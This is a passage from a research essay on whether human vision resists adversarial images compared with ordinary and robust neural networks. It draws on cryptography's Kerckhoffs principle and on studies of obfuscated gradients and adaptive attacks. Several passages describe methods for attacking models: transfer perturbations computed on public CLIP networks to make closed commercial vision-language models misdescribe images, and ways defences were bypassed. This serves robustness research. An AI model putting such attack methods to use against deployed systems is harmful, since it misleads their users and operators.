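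The attacker would then know how to make one region more active, but not necessarily how to change a person's answer. No known region is specific to crocodiles, so he would have to aim for a pattern of activity across many voxels. The scanner tests of NeuroGen and NeuroVolve targeted only the average activity of a region. For now, a robust network is probably the better guide for changing what people report, since images designed with one have already made people name the wrong animal. Brain data might help most in correcting such a network, much as Guo and colleagues refitted theirs to a monkey's neurons.

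### Adversarial examples in the scanner

Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, showed people adversarial images during fMRI, but computed the attacks on a standard object-recognition network, not on a model of the brain. Fourteen people saw 48 pictures of faces and objects for 300 milliseconds each, in four versions. One was clean, two had perturbations that made the network classify them as "gibbon", and one had random noise of similar visibility. Participants pressed a button whenever two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate.

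Their accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.2% in all four conditions, with no significant difference. But the test was easy to pass, because half of the pictures were human or animal faces. A gibbon is also an animal, so an attack that worked perfectly on those pictures would have left the correct answer unchanged. Still, the attacks allowed changes of up to 48 brightness levels, compared with 2 in the crocodile conjecture, so people's accuracy is some evidence that they resist even fairly large perturbations taken from an ordinary network.

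The brain responses seemed to depend on the kind of perturbation. Han and colleagues measured how similar the responses to different pictures were, in the brain and in the network, and compared the two patterns of similarity. In several visual areas, the brain's pattern for attacked pictures significantly resembled the network's pattern for clean ones. They suggest that the early visual cortex registers adversarial noise and a later stage corrects for it, which would fit the representation explanation.

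The data are too weak to support much of that. Responses to the clean pictures did not significantly resemble the network's pattern for the same pictures, where one would most expect a resemblance. Each person saw each version only twice, and Han and colleagues point to fMRI's low signal-to-noise ratio.

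## How robust networks look when attacked with human-level access

Nobody can attack human vision with the access that attackers of networks have, but researchers can restrict an attacker of a network to human-level access, which means few, noisy, label-only answers from a target that remembers earlier queries. They have imposed some of these limits on attackers of networks whose real weaknesses they already knew. With so little access, a robust network looks almost unbreakable, and even an ordinary one can look robust. People's resistance to attack is therefore weak evidence that they are safer than a robust network. It is better evidence that they are safer than an ordinary one, because attacks computed on one ordinary network often fool another but hardly affect people.

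### The same network at four levels of access

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacks could change each number in an image by up to 4/255, about one and a half times the crocodile conjecture's limit. The table shows how often they changed each network's answer.

| What the attacker has | Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
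|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | AutoAttack | Not reported | 44% |
| Scores | Square Attack | Over 40% | 16% |
| Labels only | SignFlip | 40% or less | 4% |
| No answers, only an ordinary surrogate | LGV | 90% | 3% |

An attacker with full access finds ten to fifteen times as many failures in the robust network as the last two attacks do, so those two attacks alone would make it look nearly perfect. Even with four times as many queries, two attacks that combine surrogates with the target's answers still did far worse on the robust network than on the ordinary one.

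An attacker fooled the ordinary network without querying it. Attacks developed on ordinary networks have very little effect on people, so this result is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the access explanation, which holds that people are just as fragile as those networks.

### A network that is safe only while its weights are secret

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, designed a defence against an attacker who can download public models and compute attacks on them, but can't train a surrogate or query the target many times. They trained a ResNet-50 to resist attacks computed on three public models, then tested it with 264 attacks, one for each combination of 24 public models and 11 methods. The most successful of these reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet from 78.6% to 63%. A white-box attack reduced it to 0%.

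So a network can withstand hundreds of transfer attacks and still have an adversarial example close to every image. The analogy with people is imperfect, since this network was trained on transfer attacks and people weren't. Training on a handful of the 264 attacks protected the network against nearly all the others, and Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are more alike than researchers had assumed. If so, many failed attempts to fool people with network-made images may amount to only a few independent tests.

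By comparison, the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept only 36% accuracy in the same test, but the public models seem to have included that network. If so, its 36% is a white-box result, and the gap between the two defences is partly due to the attacker having more access to the ResNet-50.

### Fewer answers and noisier ones

HopSkipJump needed a change about twelve times as large with 1,000 queries as with 20,000, and attacks that use the network's scores are also weaker with fewer queries. One of these, the Square Attack, changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that make the right label less likely. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 80% to 50% after 100 queries and to 18% after 1,000. The robust network's accuracy fell from 63% to 58% after 100 queries and was still 58% after 1,000.

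*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) found something similar with 50 photographs. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the attack took between 100 and 5,000 steps to succeed on many of the images. Against a robust ResNet-50, it usually succeeded within 100 steps or not at all, and only nine or ten images fell in between. An experimenter could test whether people show the same pattern by asking them about the same photographs for several more hours. If people resemble robust networks, the extra hours should produce few new successes. A better search method may not help much either. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* beat its closest rival on a robust network, but by a modest margin.

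When an attacker sees only labels and can make few queries, a robust network can appear no more robust than an ordinary one. Sitawarin and colleagues gave HopSkipJump 1,000 queries per image and measured the average L∞ change it needed. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the average was 0.028 for the ordinary network and 0.154 for the robust one. On ImageNet, the averages were 0.200 and 0.197, both about twenty times the crocodile conjecture's limit.

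The number of dimensions probably explains much of this. By the formula for random probes, 1,000 consistent answers give a gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.41 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.065 for a full-size one. The choice of attack matters too. GeoDA, another label-only attack, needed a perturbation of 0.119 for the ordinary ImageNet network and 0.166 for the robust one, so the robust network was slightly harder to fool.

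Sitawarin and colleagues also combined two of the limits that protect people. They allowed the Square Attack only 100 or 1,000 queries and added fresh random noise to every image it submitted. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the noise added to each pixel value had a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Network | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
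| Ordinary, with noise | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Robust | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Robust, with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |

After 1,000 queries, the noisy ordinary network did about as well as the robust one without noise. Noise this small probably hides the network's weaknesses more than it removes them. But this attacker saw scores, which people don't provide.

### Attacks on closed commercial models

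Outsiders can't compute the gradients of a commercial model whose weights are secret. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked several such models without using their answers during the search. They computed each perturbation on four public CLIP networks, which learn to match pictures with captions, then submitted the finished image to the commercial model. They wanted the model to describe a different picture of their choosing, and counted an attack as a success if a language model judged the description close enough to that picture.

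With changes of up to 16 brightness levels, the attack succeeded on 60% of images with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 97% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. With a limit of 4 levels, it succeeded on 13% with Astra and at most 20% with two other GPT-6 models, but 57% with xAI's Grok 4.7.

The older attacks in the same comparison show how much the results depend on the attacker's method and surrogates. Every attack on Astra in the table had a limit of 16 levels.

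| Attack | Surrogates | Success on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (2023) | One CLIP network | 0–2% |
| M-Attack, the team's earlier method | Several networks | 40% |
| M-Attack-V2, the new method | Four CLIP networks | 60% |
| M-Attack-V2 | The same four and two networks of other kinds | 73% |

Someone who knew only the 2023 attack would have thought that Astra could withstand changes of this size.

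The results are harder to interpret when the target changes instead. M-Attack succeeded on 98% of images with GPT-5 and on 40% with Astra. Astra may be more robust, or it may just have less in common with the public surrogates, and an outsider can't tell which from these two numbers. A low success rate against human vision would be ambiguous in the same way.

People mostly failed to notice the changes. Zhao and colleagues showed participants a mixture of clean and perturbed images and asked which were perturbed. Participants identified 42% of the perturbed images at 16 levels and 27% at 8. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask them to describe the pictures, so the study doesn't show whether the changes also influenced what they saw. That is worth testing because the successful perturbations tended to contain clearer shapes from the target picture.

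### An experiment with matched access

These studies impose one or two human limits at a time. A fairer comparison would impose all of them on networks and then use the same procedure on people:

1. *Targets.* Take an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one. Use full access to find the smallest change that fools each of them on the same 50 photographs.
2. *Answers.* Allow 1,000 answers per photograph, each a forced choice between the right label and one wrong label. A person could give that many in 50 minutes.
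3. *Noise.* Before the network chooses, add a random number to the difference between the two labels' scores. Set its size so that, with clearly visible probes, the network repeats its answers about as often as people do. Keep the noise at that size when the attacker turns to smaller probes. On 2% of trials, pick a label at random to imitate lapses.
4. *Memory.* Let the previous image pull on the current choice, for example with a third of the current image's strength. Let the boundary between the labels also drift slowly, as it might when a person adapts.
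5. *Measure.* Test candidate images on a fresh copy of the network with the noise and memory switched off, and record the smallest change that alters its answer.

Adding noise at the very end does not remove the network's weaknesses, so the full-access results are still the ground truth for judging the limited attack. Repeating the experiment with one limit lifted at a time would show how much each limit hinders the attacker.

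The formulas for random probes suggest roughly how large a change an attacker would need. With average human noise, 1,000 answers about a full-size image yield a gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.039, so the change must be about 26 times as large as with the exact gradient. A white-box attack can fool an ordinary ResNet-50 with an L2 change of about 0.1, so this attacker should need about 2.6. For a robust network that needed a white-box change of 3, the attacker would need 78, more than half the distance between two typical photographs. Real attacks need larger changes than these formulas predict. HopSkipJump needed 9.8 on an ordinary ResNet-50, even with consistent answers and any wrong label allowed. Still, a good label-only attack should be able to distinguish the two networks.

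Researchers should check that the attack can tell the two networks apart before using it on people. On ImageNet, the two networks looked equally robust to HopSkipJump, which shows how easily a weak attack could make everyone look equally robust. The check would serve the same purpose as the planted weakness that Zimmermann and colleagues use to test attacks on networks, without requiring researchers to plant anything in a person.

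Suppose an attack passes this check, fools the ordinary network with small changes, and fails on people. Limited access could not explain the difference, because the attacker had the same access to both. People would be more robust than an ordinary network, at least against that kind of search. If people and the robust network both resisted the attack, the experiment could not show which was more robust.

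### Why attacks spread between networks but not to people

Existing transfer experiments come close to comparing networks and people under equal access. Gaziv and colleagues computed perturbations on an ordinary network, without the gradient of a second network of the same type or of any person. The second network was still highly sensitive to the images, while people barely reacted, so the missing gradient can't be the whole explanation for why people are harder to attack.

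A defender of the access explanation can reply that the comparison wasn't equal, because a good surrogate is a form of access and the attacker had a much better one for the twin than for the people. That surrogate shared the twin's design and training.

The reply is correct but weaker than it looks, because attacks can spread between ordinary networks that aren't very alike. Sitawarin and colleagues compared perturbations computed on different networks for the same CIFAR-10 image. The average cosine similarity was only 0.04 between perturbations from two ordinary networks, compared with 0.23 for two networks trained against L∞ attacks. Gaziv and colleagues also found that robust twins responded more alike than ordinary twins.

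With a cosine of 0.04, the attacker needs about 25 times the ideal budget. For an ordinary ResNet-50, that raises the required L2 change from 0.1 to only 2.5, which is within the 6.1 that an L∞ limit of 4/255 allows. The comparison is loose because the cosine comes from small images and the budgets from large ones. But it suggests that such poor surrogates work so well because ordinary networks are extremely fragile.

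The same arithmetic limits how fragile people can be. If $\epsilon_{\text{person}}$ is the budget an attacker would need with a person's own gradient, an ordinary guide should succeed at about $\epsilon_{\text{person}}/\cos\theta$. Perturbations from an ordinary guide had almost no effect on people at any L2 budget up to 30, so

$$\cos\theta\;\lesssim\;\frac{\epsilon_{\text{person}}}{30}.$$

If people were as fragile as an ordinary network, with $\epsilon_{\text{person}}\approx 0.1$, the cosine could not be much above 0.003, which is close to the 0.0026 typical of a random direction. The strong form of the access explanation therefore requires ordinary networks to be almost useless as guides to human vision. That seems unlikely, since their perturbations swayed the participants of Elsayed and colleagues more than flipped perturbations did. The calculation can't rule out the strong form, though,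 because it treats a person's response as linear over a very large change.

The moderate form doesn't have this difficulty. If $\epsilon_{\text{person}}$ were 3, the cosine would only have to be below about 0.1, and even the cosine between two ordinary networks is lower than that.

### Surrogates of graded similarity

How well a transfer attack works depends on how fragile the target is and how closely the surrogate resembles it. Testing with one surrogate can't separate these two factors, but testing with a series of increasingly similar surrogates might.

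Djilani and colleagues provide a short series of this kind for Swin-L, a large robust network. The BASES attack succeeded on 1.3% of images with ten ordinary surrogates, and on 12.6% with robust surrogates, one of which was a smaller network of the same design and training. BASES also queries the target to decide how much weight to give each surrogate, so its results don't measure transfer alone. AutoAttack, with full access to the target, succeeded on 26%. Switching to robust surrogates therefore closed almost half the gap between BASES with ordinary surrogates and an attack with full access.

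An attack works best when the surrogate and target have had the same kind of training. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, for example, using robust surrogates cut the success rate of BASES from 81% to 18%. By that measure, people resemble robust targets, but training a surrogate to be more robust doesn't always make it more human-like. In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations from a surrogate trained with a budget of 3 disrupted people's perception more than those from surrogates trained with budgets of 1 or 10.

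A fuller experiment would start with networks as targets. The researchers would attack each target through increasingly similar surrogates: an unrelated design, a related design, a twin and finally the target itself. They would plot the smallest successful change against a measure of similarity, such as how well the surrogate predicts the target's answers to perturbed images it has not seen. Each target's curve would fall as the surrogates improve and end at the smallest change that succeeds when the target is attacked directly.

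The attacks on people would use four guides in turn: an ordinary one, a robust one, a robust one fitted to many people's answers, and one fitted to the answers of the person under attack. The similarity scores would need to be corrected for people's inconsistent answers. If the human points lay on the curve of a robust network, people would appear to be about as fragile as that network, which would support the moderate access explanation. If people needed larger changes than every network at the same level of similarity, that would favour the representation explanation.

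The strongest attack would be unavailable against a person because it would need the gradient of a near-copy of the target. The closest thing to a copy of a person is another person, whose gradient nobody can compute either.

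## Whether secrecy about the brain counts as robustness

People are protected partly because nobody knows their visual systems well enough to attack them properly. Cryptographers decided more than a century ago not to rely on an enemy's ignorance of how a system works, and researchers who test neural networks have adopted the same rule. By that rule, human robustness is unproven, although this ignorance does protect people. How long it will do so depends partly on whether different people have the same weaknesses.

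### A cipher that the enemy may capture

Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not need secrecy, so that an army loses nothing if the enemy captures it. Only the key stays secret, and the third requirement is that officers must be able to remember it without notes and change it whenever they like. Kerckhoffs objected to secret tables, code books and machines because too many people have to carry them. Petitcolas's encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern wording, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and everything else should be treated as public.

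Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought this too strict. They argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. He replied that many messages matter for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every other message in the same key. Still, his first requirement was only that the cipher be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically.

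In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which began as a confidential report in 1946, Claude Shannon assumed in his mathematical analysis that "the enemy knows the system being used". He considered this pessimistic but realistic in the long run, since users must expect their system to be found out eventually. He also distinguished theoretical secrecy, which holds against an enemy with unlimited time, from practical secrecy, which depends on how much work it takes to break the cipher. He noted that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy at all.

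### Defences that hid the gradient

Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to neural networks. Designers should assume that an attacker knows how the defence works. They may keep a small secret if they can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each query meet these conditions. A fixed random vector added to the network's output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

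Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed why this strictness is necessary. They examined nine defences from one conference whose designers all claimed they could withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. They replaced the missing gradients with those of a smooth approximation, averaged the random ones over many draws, and rewrote the optimization problem where gradients were numerically useless. This broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The designers of one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but averaging over that defence's random choices cut the network's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

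The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, which changes the network's responses instead of hiding its gradient. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are each designed for one particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen recent defences they picked, using only well-known tools, though no single attack would have worked against every one. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering how to adapt it to the new one.

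The same thing has since happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that a defence should not count as robust if it has been tested only on a fixed set of attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study that bypassed twelve defences and another that bypassed all eight it tried. It also refines its own attacks separately for each defence.

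### People under the same rule

Most tests of human vision have been the kind this guidance rejects. Nearly all the images in the experiments on people came from attacks on networks, and the experimenters seldom used people's answers to improve the next batch. The crocodile conjecture claims to hold for every perturbation within its budget, including any that an attacker with full knowledge of the observer's brain could find. So far, anything like it has been tested only by attackers who knew almost nothing about the observer's brain.

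Carlini and colleagues call the gap in robustness between people and machines "astonishingly large". They write in their guide that measuring such a gap requires a sense of each system's maximum vulnerability. Researchers can estimate this with full-access attacks for networks but not for people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The usual checks for hidden gradients are of little help with people, because they rely on comparing a gradient attack on the target with some other attack, and nobody can make that comparison for a person. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, three of which involve such a comparison. For example, an attacker without gradients should never do better than one who has them. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) likewise describes comparing the two kinds of attack as the typical way to tell real robustness from mere difficulty of attack.

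The other two signs are that larger budgets don't help the attacker and that attacks sometimes fail even with an unlimited budget. People show neither, because attacks on them work better with larger budgets, and an attacker with no limit can swap the bananas for a crocodile. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the five signs don't catch every case, so their absence proves little.

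It is reasonable to object to holding people to this standard, because the defences that failed were mostly additions to networks already known to be fragile. As far as anyone knows, human vision isn't something added to a fragile network, so the failure of all thirteen defences doesn't make it likely that human vision would fail too. It does show that a system can pass a respectable-looking test and still be easy to break.

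Kerckhoffs's complaint about code books also applies poorly to brains. An enemy can capture a code book because somebody printed it and gave it to hundreds of officers. Nobody chose to keep the brain's wiring secret, no written copy exists to steal, and people couldn't reveal their own wiring even under interrogation.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a network is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That is surely right for computing time, which an attacker can buy. But most attackers will never finish a search that requires hundreds of hours of one person's cooperation. Human vision may therefore have what Shannon called practical secrecy, even if it has no stronger protection.

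Secrecy about the brain is weaker in one respect than secrecy about a code book, because every attacker has a human visual system. He can't inspect its internal workings, but he can test images on himself for as long as he likes. Surrogate models fitted to monkey neurons and human brain scans are also improving, which fits Shannon's expectation that somebody eventually finds out how a secret system works.

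### What would play the part of the key

Some designers have given artificial networks secret keys. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) assumes that the attacker knows the network's design and training data and can see its answers, but does not have access to one keyed component. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image before the network receives it, and the defender can replace the key by retraining the network. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) suggests using different keys for the mass-market and industrial versions of a product, and changing the key in response to attacks.

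*Sitatapatra* (2019) comes closest to the human case. Its keys stop adversarial images made for one network from working on another with a different key. But an attacker with access to one protected network can still make adversarial images for it by observing its inputs and outputs.

If people's visual weaknesses depend on details of wiring that differ from person to person, those differences would protect them even if the general plan of the visual system were public. An image tailored to one person would be mostly harmless to others, so an attacker would have to start again with each new victim.

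Carlini and colleagues require a secret to be replaceable and impossible to extract, and a person's neural wiring meets neither condition. Nobody can replace it after a leak, and although learning and ageing change a visual system, they don't do so on demand or necessarily where an attacker has found a weakness. An attacker can also extract the wiring, because every answer a person gives reveals a little about it.

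Information theory gives a minimum for the number of answers required. Suppose that the secret is the direction of a person's gradient at one photograph, in $d$ dimensions, and that the attacker starts with no idea of it. To reach a cosine of $\cos\theta$ with the true direction, he needs about

$$H\approx\frac d2\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-\cos^2\theta}$$

bits, and a choice between two buttons supplies at most one. For a standard colour image and a cosine of 0.5, that means about 31,000 answers, or 26 hours at three seconds each, however cleverly he chooses his questions. Random probes needed 79,000. Shannon made a similar calculation for ciphers and found that about thirty letters of intercepted text are enough to determine the key of a simple substitution cipher. A person's key is much longer, and noisy answers make it slower to extract, but a determined attacker with a cooperative subject could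 still get a useful part of it.

Internal noise is the only human secret that meets both conditions. It is new on every trial and can't be predicted from any number of past answers. But it is also the easiest to get around, because averaging over it only about triples the number of questions needed when the changes are plainly visible.

A person's wiring also differs from a cipher key in that even a rough model of the person is useful to an attacker, whereas a wrong key is normally useless. By the earlier estimate for pooled answers, individual differences in wiring would raise the budget an attacker needs tenfold only if people's gradients shared no more than about 1% of their squared length.

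### How far people's weaknesses agree

If people's weaknesses are mostly shared, human vision is close to Shannon's system with a single key. One good model of human vision would reveal the weaknesses of everyone, including people who had never taken part in an experiment. Kerckhoffs's point about broken messages would also apply, because attackers would only have to find a weakness once to use it on every later victim.

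People tend to fail on the same images. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a comparison with more than 85,000 trials, in which 90 observers largely agreed about which images were easy or hard to recognize. Many of the images were distorted, for instance by noise or blurring. Even the best networks agreed with people only about half as well as people agreed with one another. This suggests that human observers process images similarly, but blurring also removes the same information for everyone, so some agreement is unsurprising. It doesn't follow that people would agree about a fine pattern that an attacker had searched for.

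The images of Gaziv and colleagues are better evidence because they came from a search that used no human data. At an L2 budget of 30, the pooled disruption rate was 90%. If each participant contributed the same number of trials, at most one in five could still have named the original animal more than half the time, so susceptibility to these images must be widespread.

Pooled answers also can't show whether individual participants were undecided. Gaziv and colleagues aimed some images at two categories at once, such as frog and bird. If answers split evenly, half the participants may have seen a frog and half a bird, or each may have been undecided. Only repeated answers from the same people could distinguish these cases.

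A network with no information about individuals can only find weaknesses that many people share, so its success doesn't show that personal weaknesses are rare. Wei and colleagues tailored ambiguous digits to pairs of participants, and their results suggest that some personal differences exist and that an experimenter can exploit them slightly. At large budgets, one model already works on most people. At budgets as small as the crocodile conjecture's, nobody has found either shared or personal weaknesses, so the two can't yet be compared.

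### Being safe and being a good example

Debates about human adversarial examples often merge the question of how safe people are today with the question of whether human vision shows that robust perception is possible and how to build it.

For the first question, an attacker's ignorance should count fully toward robustness. Carlini and colleagues accept that a test's purpose determines how to run it. Someone protecting a particular spam filter from attackers who can't see inside it will test it differently from someone who wants to know a self-driving car's worst case. A realistic attacker of human perception has human-level access and perhaps a robust network as a guide. People seem safe from such an attacker when the changes are too small to notice. They are less safe from visible edits that turn one animal into another, but those would be hard to use without anyone seeing that the picture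 had changed.

This safety could end, and people couldn't do much about it. Kerckhoffs distinguished a cipher for a brief exchange among a few people from one that has to serve an army indefinitely. He set his six requirements for the second kind, because its users can't change their arrangements whenever they like. A person's visual system has to last a lifetime, so it is more like the army's cipher.

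The second question matters to engineers because they still lack a good defence, and human vision would be worth copying if it can do better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training still withstands attacks but scales poorly to large models, doesn't carry over to other types of attack, and reduces accuracy on clean images. Methods with a mathematical guarantee typically cover only changes too small for people to see.

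But an exact software copy of one person's visual system would end this secrecy, because an attacker who obtained it would have white-box access. If tiny changes fooled the copy, human vision would no longer be an example of robust perception, although the person would have been safe until the copy existed. If the copy withstood every attack, that would be strong evidence against the access explanation, and engineers would have a design to study. People's resistance to attackers who lack such a copy is good evidence about their safety so far, but much weaker evidence about which result to expect.
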